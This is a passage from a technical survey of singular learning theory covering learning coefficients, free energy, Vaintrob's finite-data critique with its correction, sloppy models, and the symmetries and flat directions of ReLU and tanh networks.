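with an error that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The hard part of Watanabe's proof deals with the random difference between the training loss and the expected loss, which this argument ignores. If the model cannot represent the truth exactly, the theorem needs a further condition. The variance of the difference in log loss between w and w₀ must be at most a constant times K(w). *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the theory is inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite n, and some critics doubt that real datasets are large enough for the limit to apply.

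For a regular model, λ log n is the classical penalty of ½ log n per parameter. Levine explains the penalty by noting that the posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), whose volume is proportional to n^(−p/2). The classical derivation approximates the posterior by a Gaussian, whose volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Hessian. At the point (1, 1) of the neuron's curve, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so the determinant is zero and the approximate volume is infinite. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) rejects the Gaussian approximation for neural networks because of this problem.

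The free energy also determines how well the learner predicts. The expected log loss on the next data point equals the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1, and λ log n increases by about λ/n. If the model can represent the truth, the expected generalisation error is therefore λ/n for a learner that averages its predictions over the posterior. With 10,000 data points and λ = 1/2, this error is 0.00005, half that of a regular model with two parameters. Watanabe shows that the formula also includes a quantity called the singular fluctuation if the learner raises the likelihood to a power other than one.

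Different regions of a network's parameter space can have different values of λ. Murfet described to Filan a loss with a global minimum where ten parameters matter, which gives λ = 5, and a higher minimum where only eight matter, which gives λ = 4. Suppose the higher minimum has an excess loss of 0.001. Ignoring smaller terms, its region has the lower free energy while 0.001n is below log n, which holds up to about 9,100 data points. After that, the posterior jumps to the more accurate minimum. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition, and notes that the region with the lowest free energy is not always the one that generalises best. In this example the generalisation errors are 0.001 + 4/n and 5/n, so the more accurate minimum generalises better from 1,000 data points onwards, but the posterior stays at the other minimum until about 9,100.

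The formula does not show which functions have a small λ. The online essay *my criticism of singular learning theory* objects that they need not be simple in any intuitive sense, and constructs a polynomial model with 15 parameters to show this. A model with one parameter is enough to show the problem. The loss θ² has λ = 1/2 at zero. If we write θ = w³, the model can represent the same functions, but the loss is w⁶ and λ is 1/6. Changes of coordinates that are smooth in both directions leave λ unchanged, but the cube root is not smooth at zero. A designer could thus give almost any function a small λ. In the discussion of the essay, a defender of the theory answers that λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model, but concedes that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data.

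### What a continuous symmetry contributes

Near an optimum where the generator of a continuous symmetry is not zero, we can choose coordinates so that the symmetry changes only one of them. K does not depend on that coordinate, so the coordinate adds nothing to λ. If W0 is a smooth surface of dimension d and K has positive curvature in the other p − d directions, then λ = (p − d)/2.

In the 784-512-512-10 network of the previous section, p/2 is 334,853, and the 1,024 rescalings would reduce this to 334,341. A network with no other degeneracy would therefore have a learning coefficient close to the classical value. Murfet told Filan that symmetries of this kind would be a "boring technical thing" on their own. He is interested in degeneracy because different solutions can have different kinds of it, so Bayesian learning trades degeneracy off against accuracy.

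Symmetry also does not explain why a loss vanishes to higher order. The loss x⁴ has no continuous symmetry, but its λ is half that of x². Rescaling does not explain the additional logarithm of (xy)² either. The logarithm comes from the origin, where the generator of the rescaling is zero.

Dividing out the rescalings turns (xy)² into v², which has m = 1, and moves the logarithm into the prior. More points of the square have products near zero than near any other value, so a uniform prior on the square becomes a density on the quotient proportional to log(1/|v|), which is infinite at v = 0. The quotient gives the right free energy only if one uses this density as the prior. In general, according to Watanabe, the neighbourhood of a singularity becomes infinite-dimensional in the quotient, so taking the quotient does not make the singularity easier to understand.

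### Why exceptional points can dominate

The uniqueness theorems for tanh networks exclude a zero-volume set of exceptional parameters, and singularities also have zero volume. Singular learning theorists argue against ignoring singularities, because the parameters near a singularity have positive probability and behave almost like it. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, from the same tutorial series, describes this as shifting attention from points to neighbourhoods.

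For K = (xy)², the near-optimal parameters concentrate around the crossing as the threshold on K shrinks. The small square where x and y are between −0.1 and 0.1 makes up 1% of the area of the full square, but it contains 18% of the parameters with K ≤ 10⁻⁴, 55% of those with K ≤ 10⁻⁸ and 76% of those with K ≤ 10⁻¹⁶. The share approaches 100% slowly, because the ratio of the near-optimal volume around the crossing to that along the rest of the axes grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. Where three lines cross, this ratio grows as a power of 1/ε, so the share near the origin approaches 100% much faster.

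This conclusion depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often use as a neutral choice, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix and is therefore zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that λ is at least p/2 under this prior, so a singular model loses its advantage over a regular one.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Large networks are trained by gradient descent, which produces a single parameter rather than a posterior, and Watanabe's theorems do not cover this process. The theory's supporters acknowledge this gap. Levine calls the link to gradient descent a central open question, and Murfet told Filan that applying predictions about Bayesian learning to gradient descent is not rigorously justified. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian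 learning in small models and only conjecturally related to the stages seen in ordinary training.

The loss (xy)² shows how large the difference can be. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps x² − y² constant, so a run that starts at (2, 1) ends at (√3, 0). A run reaches the origin, where the axes cross, only if x and y start equal in size, which has probability zero. In the discussion of the online essay *My impression of singular learning theory*, one participant accepts that noisy training would find broad basins but sees no mechanism that would draw it to points where several basins intersect. The essay's author also asks why the location should matter, since every point on the axes computes the same function. Another participant answers that training stops before it reaches W0. For example, stopping 0.01 away from W0 leaves an excess loss of 10⁻⁴ at (0.01, 1) but only 10⁻⁸ at (0.01,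 0.01).

The usual argument connecting stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to the Bayesian posterior relies on the noise in SGD, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) approximates small-step SGD as a Langevin process, which is gradient descent with added random noise. In the long run, such a process visits parameters in proportion to a tempered posterior, which is a posterior with the likelihood raised to some power. The argument assumes that the batches are uniformly sampled and much smaller than the dataset, and that the covariance of the gradient noise varies slowly with the parameters.

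*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) supplies the missing mechanism for Langevin noise of equal strength in all directions. Suppose the process for (xy)² starts on the x-axis, away from the origin. Noise keeps moving y slightly away from zero, and whenever y is not zero, gradient descent also pushes the process along the axis towards the origin. Averaged over the fluctuations of y, this push is proportional to 1/|x|, so it grows without limit near the origin. In the limit of a small learning rate, the process reaches the origin and stays there. For x⁴y², the process moves along the x-axis until it hits the y-axis, where the local λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2, and then continues along the y-axis.

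For general analytic losses, Larsson derives the same kind of movement, from regions whose volume shrinks faster to regions whose volume shrinks more slowly. Larsson identifies a candidate for the limiting process on each region but does not prove that the actual process converges to it. The result also concerns the training loss on a fixed sample, whereas λ in Watanabe's theorems is defined for the expected loss.

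It is less certain that real training noise has this effect. If a network fits every example perfectly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero at the optimum, so the batch noise vanishes there. SGD on (xy)² with target zero can then stop anywhere on the axes. In this case the noise strength changes sharply near W0, which violates the assumption that it varies slowly. The connection is more plausible when noisy labels or deliberately added noise keep the parameters moving.

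Some empirical evidence comes from Murfet, who reported that transformers with about three million parameters pass through four or five stages during training that are mostly invisible in the loss curve. These stages resemble the jumps of the posterior that singular learning theory predicts, but researchers had proposed stagewise development for independent reasons, so the stages do not support this theory specifically.

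### Networks that are not analytic

Watanabe's theorems assume an analytic loss because smoothness is not enough for the volume law. For example, the function exp(−1/x²), set to zero at x = 0, has derivatives of every order. The region where it is at most ε extends a distance of 1/√(log 1/ε) on either side of zero. This distance shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ describes the region's volume.

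Tanh, softmax and the SiLU function used in current language models are analytic, but ReLU has a kink at zero. Averaging over inputs removes the kink from the loss at some parameter values but not at others. For the neuron with target ReLU(x), the excess loss is (wq − 1)² for positive w and 1 + w²q² for negative w, so its slope in w jumps at w = 0 unless q is zero. But all the optima have positive w, and the loss near them is a polynomial, so the earlier calculation of λ is valid. With target zero, the loss is w²q² everywhere, so it has no kink.

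Deep ReLU networks need separate proofs. In *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) assume that a ReLU network with Gaussian noise generates the data and that the model is at least as wide and deep as that network. They show that the expected free energy is at most nS + λ_ReLU·log n plus a constant, where S is the entropy of the data. If the inputs are bounded, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the generating network. For example, a generating network with layer widths 10-5-1 has 61 parameters, so λ_ReLU is 30.5, however many extra neurons and layers the model has.

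The proof uses optima in which the surplus neurons never fire, so their weights can vary freely within a region without increasing the penalty. Restricting the integral to these parameters can only lower the marginal likelihood, so the result is an upper bound on the free energy. The bound still supports the theory's main claim about complexity for a non-analytic network, because it depends on the network that generated the data and not on the size of the model.

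## The view that approximate flatness matters more at real dataset sizes

Watanabe's limit holds the network fixed while the dataset size n grows. Dmitry Vaintrob doubts that real datasets are large enough for this limit to apply, because real networks have so many parameters. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes this argument in general, and *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* works it out for one small network. Vaintrob accepts the theorems and agrees that the volume of the low-loss region governs how well a Bayesian learner generalises. The disagreement is about what determines this volume at ordinary n.

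### A coefficient that changes with n

On a plot of log V(ε) against log ε, the volume law approaches a straight line of slope λ as ε goes to zero. The effective coefficient λ(n) is the slope of the curve at ε = 1/n. It is roughly the rate at which the free energy grows with log n, after subtracting n times the loss. *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) introduced a related quantity, the learning capacity, by treating sample size as an inverse temperature and applying the definition of heat capacity. Experiments on trained networks measure λ(n), not λ. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* makes this distinction for the method of Lau and colleagues, which works at finite n.

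The two coefficients can differ even with one parameter. Adding any positive multiple of x² to the loss x⁴ gives it positive curvature at zero, so λ jumps from 1/4 to 1/2. But λ(n) rises gradually with the number of data points. For x⁴ + 0.01x², it is 0.26 at about 90 data points, 0.33 at 5,000 and 0.46 at about 90,000. With 90 data points, the learner behaves almost as if the loss were still x⁴.

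Vaintrob's first argument is that exact singularities are unstable under small changes to the loss. A typical loss is not singular beyond what the architecture forces on it, in the same sense that a typical continuous function is not a polynomial, although polynomials can approximate it as closely as we like. A loss can deviate slightly from an idealised singular one for many reasons. For example, the network may have to approximate a polynomial with sigmoids, or its inputs may be a finite set of points where the idealised solution uses a whole circle. The limiting λ is then the regular value, apart from a correction for architectural symmetries that is much smaller than the measured degeneracy.

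Some singularities are more stable than this suggests. A network with surplus neurons has singular optima for every distribution of inputs, and these usually disappear only if the target changes so that the network needs every neuron to represent it or cannot represent it exactly. The second case is probably common with natural data. Even then, the x⁴ example shows that a nearby singular loss can predict λ(n) well over a useful range of n. The argument from instability therefore rules out only a literal reading of the limit, and Vaintrob then asks when a singular loss is a good enough approximation at the n we care about.

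### Two cases without a dominant singularity

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives two cases where Vaintrob thinks no such approximation works. The first is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed p. Small networks often memorise the training examples and only much later start to generalise, which researchers call grokking. Vaintrob relies on a mean-field analysis of modular addition, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many parts by their average effect. To a first approximation, each neuron's input weights are an independent random draw from one fixed distribution, and the sum over many neurons is close to the right answer because their errors average out.

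The free energy is then roughly the number of neurons times a fixed amount per neuron. This amount is an integral over the whole distribution of weights, so no small neighbourhood of a singular point dominates it. It need not be rational, whereas Watanabe's λ always is. This doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorem, which concerns the limit of large n, but it does mean that the network has not reached that limit. According to Vaintrob, experiments with noisy gradient descent confirm the mean-field predictions, which should hold for n up to some exponential in the number of neurons.

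The other case is the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller ones, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of adjusting large models with little compute. The free energy depends on the weight matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. The exact theory works if some singular values are zero and n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. In trained networks, however, the i-th singular value is often roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 4,096th value is still 3.6% of the largest, and the 1,000th and 1,001st differ by 0.04%, so any cutoff would treat one value as zero and keep another that is almost the same.

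Vaintrob reports that predictions with such a cutoff get even the power law of the free energy wrong, but leaves out the calculation. Vaintrob also concedes that the singular values outside the power law might contribute most, or that factorising a fixed matrix might be a poor model of learning. Modular addition is the stronger evidence of the two cases because both a worked theory and experiments support it.

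### Learning the zero function

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob chose an example that should favour singular learning theory, since it has an exact and well-studied singularity. The network has one input x, 128 tanh neurons, one output and no biases, so it computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

with 256 parameters. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with variance one, and the target is zero for every input. Up to a constant factor, K is the average of f(x)².

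We can split this average into separate contributions with the Hermite polynomials, which for Gaussian inputs play the part that sine waves play for periodic signals. There is one for each degree, starting with 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. The average of the product of any two different ones is zero, and the average square of each is one. If c_k is the coefficient of the k-th polynomial in f, then

K = c₁² + c₃² + c₅² + …,

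where the even terms are missing because tanh is an odd function.

The coefficients shrink rapidly because tanh is so smooth. When tanh is extended to complex numbers, the points nearest the real line where it becomes infinite are ±iπ/2, and their distance from the line, π/2, sets the rate of decay. For input weights between −1 and 1, c_k² falls roughly as exp(−π√k), reaching the order of 10⁻⁷ at k = 25 and 10⁻¹⁴ at k = 99. Vaintrob checked the decay on random networks using a numerical integration formula. Averaging over random inputs to the same accuracy would take more samples than the largest training sets contain.

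A term much smaller than 1/n has no noticeable effect on a learner with n data points. The terms that matter are therefore those with √k below log n/π. At a million data points these are the ten odd values of k up to 19. Each term imposes at most one constraint on the parameters and so adds at most 1/2 to the effective coefficient, which gives λ(n) a ceiling of about 5. For general n the ceiling is

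λ(n) ≲ ¼(log n/π)².

Vaintrob conjectured that λ(n) grows as (log n)², which would make the free energy grow as (log n)³, compared with log n in the limiting theory. A sampling experiment agreed with the conjecture, although Vaintrob warns that such sampling is unreliable for large n.

The conclusion about astronomical data came from comparing this growth with the limit. Setting all the weights of one layer to zero makes the output zero, whatever the other layer's weights are. This fixes 128 parameters and leaves 128 free, so λ is at most 64. Vaintrob took λ to be exactly 64, believing that the intersections of such sets do not lower it further. By the formula above, the ceiling reaches 64 only when log n is 16π, which means n is about 7 × 10²¹ data points.

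### The limiting value is 5.65

The crossings do lower λ, and by a factor of 11. To see why, suppose that all 128 input weights are of size δ, and write b_h = δβ_h, where the numbers β_h are of ordinary size. The power series of tanh contains only odd powers, so

f(x) = t₁δS₁x + t₃δ³S₃x³ + t₅δ⁵S₅x⁵ + …,

where the t's are the fixed coefficients of the series and S_k is the sum of a_hβ_h^k over all neurons. For K to be at most ε, each term must be at most about √ε. If δ is small, the high powers of δ make the later terms small enough without any help from the output weights.

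Suppose we leave only the first i terms to the output weights. The next term contains δ^(2i+1), so we choose δ = ε^(1/(4i+2)), which makes this power equal to √ε. The volume of the region then has two factors:

- The 128 input weights must all be of size δ, which gives a factor δ¹²⁸.
- The sums S₁, S₃, …, S_(2i−1) must be at most √ε/δ, √ε/δ³ and so on. Their product is ε^(i/2)/δ^(i²), because the first i odd numbers add up to i².

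Multiplying the two and inserting δ gives a volume proportional to ε raised to the power

i/2 + (128 − i²)/(4i + 2) = (128 + i² + i)/(4i + 2).

The smallest exponent gives the largest volume. The exponent is 64 (Vaintrob's value) for i = 0, 21.7 for i = 1 and 10 for i = 3. It reaches its minimum of 260/46, or about 5.65, at i = 11 and is larger again at i = 12. The input weights hardly need to shrink to reach this minimum, since δ is still 0.32 when i = 11 and ε = 10⁻²³.

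This argument shows only that λ is at most 5.65, since some other arrangement of weights might occupy even more volume. The proof that none does comes from Aoyagi and Watanabe's *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation*. For H neurons the exact value is

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where i is the integer part of √H. For large H this is close to √H/2. The formula also follows from a more general theorem that Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, proved for networks with one input and any number of outputs.

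These theorems assume bounded inputs, and Vaintrob's inputs are Gaussian, but λ is the same. The scaling argument also works for Gaussian inputs, so λ is no larger. It is also no smaller, because the Gaussian density on [−1, 1] is at least 0.48 times the uniform density, so the Gaussian loss is at least 0.48 times the loss for uniform inputs.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a rule for this calculation that also covers other activation functions. The rule adds the exponents in the activation's power series, smallest first, until the sum reaches the number of input weights. The upper bound is half the number of exponents used, counting the last one as a fraction if only part of it fits. For tanh the exponents are the odd numbers. With 128 input weights, the first 11 exponents sum to 121, and the remaining 7 is 7/23 of the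 next exponent, so the count is 11.30 and the bound is 5.65. For SiLU the exponents are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the bound is 5.89.

### How much data the limit needs

With the correct λ, the upper bound on λ(n) reaches the limiting value of 5.65 at about three million data points instead of 7 × 10²¹. The estimate ignores constant factors, which could shift either number by a few powers of ten, but not by fifteen. Because the count of Hermite terms bounds λ(n) only from above, λ(n) itself may not reach 5.65 until considerably later. The calculation therefore no longer shows that the limit is out of reach for this network, but it doesn't show that ordinary datasets reach it.

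The scaling argument may also explain why λ(n) stops growing. Halving all the input weights shrinks the volume by a factor of 2¹²⁸, but it also loosens the constraints on the sums S₁, S₃ and so on by factors of 2, 8, 32 and so on. If i terms matter, this loosening increases the volume by a factor of 2^(i²). While n is small, few terms matter and halving the weights reduces the volume overall. Once 12 terms matter, the increase exceeds the reduction, since 144 is more than 128, and from then on the learner shrinks its input weights instead of meeting further constraints. So the quadratic growth and the exact singularity describe the same network, at smaller and larger n respectively.

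Benjamin Gerraty, who works on singular learning theory, pointed out the error in a comment on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. Vaintrob agreed and added that Watanabe had emailed to say the same. But Vaintrob argued that the main problem remained, because the limiting λ still grows with the width of the network and the number of Hermite terms within reach grows very slowly with n.

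The arithmetic supports this view for wider networks of the same kind. For the ceiling, ¼(log n/π)², to reach √H/2, log n must grow at least in proportion to the fourth root of H. A network with 10,000 tanh neurons has λ = 50, and the ceiling reaches 50 only at about 2 × 10¹⁹ data points. The original claim was wrong by many orders of magnitude for 128 neurons, but its conclusion holds for this network, which is about 80 times as wide.

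Gerraty's second objection was that λ does not always grow with width. In a linear network with one input and one output, for example, the loss depends only on the sum of the products a_hb_h, so λ is 1/2 however many hidden units there are. Gerraty cited theorems in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) showing that λ is independent of width for linear networks followed by a softmax, and under some conditions for ReLU networks. With one input and no biases, a ReLU network's output is a straight line on each side of zero, so two slopes determine it and λ is at most 1. When λ is independent of width, the amount of data needed to reach the limit may be too.

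Vaintrob accepted the point about linear networks and added that a network whose activation function has widely spaced powers would also have a low λ. Kurumadani's rule confirms this. With the powers 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, a budget of 128 covers only the first five powers and a small fraction of the sixth, so λ is at most about 2.5.

The number of inputs also matters. Vaintrob thinks that the gap between the limit and realistic n does not arise because the example is simple, and that messier data would probably widen it. But with a single input there is only one Hermite polynomial of each degree, so 128 neurons can be independent only through very high-degree polynomials with tiny coefficients. With ten inputs there are 10 polynomials of degree one and 220 of degree three. Kurumadani's bound for 128 tanh neurons is then 64, and the learner can meet 128 constraints without going beyond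 degree three, so it need not involve the exponentially small terms that delay the limit in Vaintrob's example.

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, uses the same zero-function problem to argue that singularities matter even in wide networks. The paper compares a network that learns all its weights with one whose input weights stay fixed at random values. The fully trained network has a smaller generalisation error, even though it learns more parameters. The network with fixed input weights is a regular model, with λ = H/2 for H neurons and one output. With 128 neurons, one input and one output, its limiting generalisation error is therefore 64/n, compared with 5.65/n for the fully trained network. With 10,000 neurons, 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the error is 500,000/n with fixed input weights and at most about 13,700/n with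 full training.

These figures hold in the limit of large n, and Vaintrob's objection applies to them too. In Watanabe's derivation, each independent combination of the fixed neurons adds its full 1/(2n) to the error only when n is much larger than the inverse of its average squared size. With one input, most of these sizes are tiny, for the same reason that the Hermite coefficients are. The same upper bound on λ(n) applies whether the input weights are fixed or learned. At a million data points, both networks therefore have an effective coefficient of at most about 5, and the elevenfold advantage has not yet appeared.

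Other defenders of the theory reply that only experiments can show when an asymptotic formula becomes accurate, and that the free-energy formula has worked surprisingly well in small models with moderate n. Vaintrob grants this for models with about 20 parameters, and for some linear and quadratic ones. Depth adds a difficulty because later layers can filter out errors made by earlier ones, so parameters far from any singularity may reach a loss so low that no realistic dataset could distinguish them from exact optima. Another participant in the discussion pointed to a paper by Chen and Murfet on effective losses that ignore some patterns in the data. Vaintrob considers the paper interesting but unrelated, because it still studies the geometry of a loss rather than the combined volume of many approximately flat directions.

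Vaintrob wants to keep singularities in learning theory, and compares them to symmetries in statistical physics. Physicists discovered many phase transitions in idealised symmetric systems and then found the same behaviour in systems without the symmetry. Singularities may be useful in the same way, especially in small parts of a network, such as the few Fourier components it uses for modular addition.

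### Sloppy models

Physicists and statisticians use the term "sloppy" for models in which approximate flatness dominates. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) summarises work by Transtrum and colleagues, who found that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix in such models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. The smallest eigenvalues are tiny but not zero, even in strictly regular models.

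Suppose the loss along one direction is κx² and x ranges from −1 to 1. While n is well below 1/κ, the data do not restrict x and the direction adds nothing to λ(n). Once n is well above 1/κ, it adds 1/2. If the eigenvalues are spaced a factor of ten apart, λ(n) rises by 1/2 with each tenfold increase in data, until n is large enough for every direction to contribute. Such a model has no singularity, but the coefficient measured with little data would be far below p/2.

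Vaintrob's network has both kinds of flatness. At optima where the output weights are zero and the input weights have various ordinary sizes, the Hessian has a sloppy spectrum, with 128 positive eigenvalues, most of them extremely small. At the origin, where all the weights are zero, every eigenvalue is exactly zero and only the higher-order terms of the loss restrict the parameters.

Shirodkar proposes a way to tell what the paper calls dead directions from sloppy ones. Along a dead direction, K vanishes as t^(2k), where t is the distance to the optimum and k is a whole number of at least 2. The Fisher matrix's curvature along this direction falls as t^(2k−2), so its rate of decay gives k and the direction's contribution to λ, which in the simplest case is 1/(2k). Along a sloppy direction, the curvature levels off at a small positive value. On three controlled families of models, Shirodkar's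 measurements matched the predicted contributions.

In practice, the test can only measure curvature down to some smallest distance. For a model whose squared error is x⁴ + 0.01x², the curvature is about 0.40 at a distance of 0.32 and 0.045 at 0.1, and levels off at 0.01 at smaller distances. Someone who stopped measuring at 0.32 would see nearly the same decay as for x⁴ and would conclude that the direction is dead.

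## Flat directions that belong to one solution or one dataset

A trained optimum can have flat directions that do not come from the architecture's symmetries. Rescaling is the only continuous symmetry that a ReLU architecture has for all weights, and a plain tanh architecture has none, but particular weights or data can leave many other parameters without effect. Some of the resulting flat directions hold for every possible input, while others exist only because the data are limited, and more data can remove them.

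### Inactive, always-active and duplicate neurons

A ReLU network with one hidden layer has d inputs, H hidden neurons and m outputs. Each neuron has a vector w of d incoming weights, a bias b and m outgoing weights. It is active on one side of its activation boundary, the set of inputs x where w·x + b = 0.

A neuron that never fires has d + m + 1 flat directions, one for each of its weights and its bias, whereas an ordinary neuron has only one. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, as pixel brightnesses do, a neuron never fires when its bias is below minus the sum of its positive incoming weights.

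A neuron that fires on every input acts linearly. Suppose ℓ neurons do so, with incoming weights V, biases b and outgoing weights U. Together they add U(Vx + b) to the output. As between two linear layers, we can replace V by CV, b by Cb and U by UC⁻¹ for any invertible matrix C close to the identity. This gives ℓ² directions. We can also add a small vector t to b and subtract Ut from the output biases, which gives another ℓ.

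Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study this case in layers whose inputs are never negative, as in every layer that follows a ReLU layer. A neuron in such a layer always fires if its weights and bias are positive. Ten such neurons, in a layer with more than ten inputs and outputs, have 110 flat directions, ten of which are ordinary rescalings.

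Two neurons are duplicates if one's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's. Their outputs are then proportional, so we can lower the outgoing weights of one and raise those of the other to compensate. This adds m directions to the two rescalings. Liam Carroll, who works on singular learning theory, gives an example with one input and both outgoing weights fixed at 1:

ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) = ReLU(x) whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1 and neither weight is negative.

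The optima form a straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and at each end one neuron is unnecessary. For inputs spread evenly between −√6 and √6, the excess loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² while both weights are positive. Past the end at (0, 1), w₁ is negative and the excess loss is w₁² + (w₂ − 1)², which has positive curvature in both directions. If the outgoing weights q₁ and q₂ can vary too, the condition for an optimum becomes q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ = 1 for positive w₁ and w₂. These optima form a three-dimensional surface, with two directions from rescaling and one from the exchange between the neurons.

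### A classification for one hidden layer

Carroll's 2021 thesis classifies W0 for networks with two inputs, one hidden ReLU layer and one output. It assumes that the data come from a network of the same kind that has no unnecessary neurons and a different boundary for each neuron. The proof compares folds, the lines along which the function's slope changes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same folds, and the change of slope at each fold restricts the weights of the neurons that produce it.

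If the model has exactly as many neurons as the true network, three kinds of symmetry remain. Two are the familiar rescalings and permutations. The third, reversal of orientation, comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Replacing a neuron by its mirror image, which fires on the other side of the same boundary, changes the output by a linear function. If several neurons reverse together and the sum of qᵢwᵢ over them is zero, these linear functions add up to a constant, which the output bias can absorb. For example,

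ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1).

Reversal is a discrete symmetry, so it adds no flat direction.

If the model has more neurons than it needs, each surplus neuron either contributes only a constant, because its incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, or shares a boundary with another neuron. The number of free directions differs between these cases. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, for example, a neuron has 795 parameters. If its outgoing weights are zero, the other 785 are free. If its incoming weights are zero, only the bias and the 10 outgoing weights are free, and the output biases compensate for any change in them. A neuron that shares a boundary with another also has 11 free directions. These cases form different sheets of W0, which meet at some points, such as where all the incoming and outgoing weights are zero.

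Carroll assumes that every non-constant neuron leaves a fold in the function. This fails when there are two or more surplus neurons, because ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a) is zero for every a. A complete list must therefore include pairs of neurons that cancel each other, whose shared boundary can lie anywhere.

*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) covers networks with any number of inputs and outputs. Apart from a list of immediate symmetries, equivalent parameters arise only from the identity behind reversal. Ramakrishnan also found a counterexample to a uniqueness lemma of Grigsby and colleagues. It is a network with three neurons whose incoming weights, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero. All three neurons can therefore reverse together, even though the network meets the lemma's conditions.

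Parameters with no symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling are dense, so additional symmetries require coincidences among the weights. But as with tanh, these coincidences occur at every exact solution if the network has surplus neurons.

### Kinks that slide between layers

With a second hidden layer, a kink in the first can disappear from the function without any neuron being constant or duplicated. The simplest case is

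ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − 1 − t) = ReLU(x − 1) for every t ≥ −1.

The inner neuron has its kink at x = −t, where the outer neuron is still off. Changing t moves this kink within the region where the function is zero, and the matching change in the outer bias keeps the function the same. t can decrease only to −1, where the inner neuron's kink reaches the function's kink at x = 1. More generally, Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that a first-layer neuron's boundary can move this way if every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from that neuron and no other positive weight or bias.

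For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, they also prove that a generic parameter has symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling only if some second-layer neuron always or never fires, or the second layer hides a boundary of the first. The signs of the second layer's weights and biases determine which of these conditions hold. If positive and negative signs are equally likely, about 85% of parameters have no additional symmetry when both hidden layers have width 5, and about 99% when both have width 10.

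The 85% is far above the 25% that Grigsby and colleagues measured for three hidden layers of width 5. The third layer may account for the difference, or their method may have underestimated the share.

Deeper networks are harder to classify because checking neighbouring layers is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which each pair of consecutive layers determines its own weights up to permutation and rescaling, but the three layers together do not determine theirs. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) also finds symmetries that span at least three layers and cannot be produced by any sequence of single-layer changes. It gives a complete set of rules for turning one ReLU network into any other with the same function. Some of these rules can change the architecture, so the set does not directly give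 the number of flat directions at a parameter.

### Freedom from a finite training sample

A small training sample can leave far more freedom than any of these mechanisms. Fitting k examples exactly with m outputs imposes km equations on the p parameters. If the equations are independent at a solution, the nearby solutions form a smooth surface of dimension p − km. Redundant equations usually leave a larger surface. (There are exceptions, such as x² + y² = 0, which has two unknowns but only one solution. For a smooth network, they can occur only for a set of labels with zero volume.)

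For the 784-512-512-10 network, fitting 60,000 images exactly with ten outputs each imposes 600,000 equations on 669,706 parameters. This typically leaves at least 69,706 flat directions, 68 times the number of rescalings. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, there are many more equations than parameters, so this count does not imply any flat directions on the full training set.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe part of this freedom explicitly. They take a block with output Uσ(VX), where the columns of X are k inputs of dimension d, and assume that the number of hidden neurons H is larger than k. First, choose k neurons, called B, whose activations on the k inputs form an invertible matrix σ(V_B X). Next, change all the incoming and outgoing weights of the other H − k neurons, called C, in any way.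 Finally, restore the original outputs Y by setting the outgoing weights of B to

U_B = (Y − U_C σ(V_C X)) σ(V_B X)⁻¹.

Such a change is a data-dependent symmetry, because the compensation depends on X. The family has (H − k)(d + m) directions. With 10 inputs, 100 tanh neurons, one output and 20 examples, the block has 1,100 parameters and the family has 80 × 11 = 880 directions. The architecture itself has no continuous symmetry. The full solution surface has dimension 1,100 − 20 = 1,080. The other 200 directions change the incoming weights of B, which the construction keeps fixed.

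Each of the 880 basic directions changes one weight of a single neuron in C and the outgoing weights of the 20 neurons in B. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that any smooth deformation of the weights that preserves the outputs and is confined to a bounded region can be split into finitely many steps, each changing at most k + 1 neurons.

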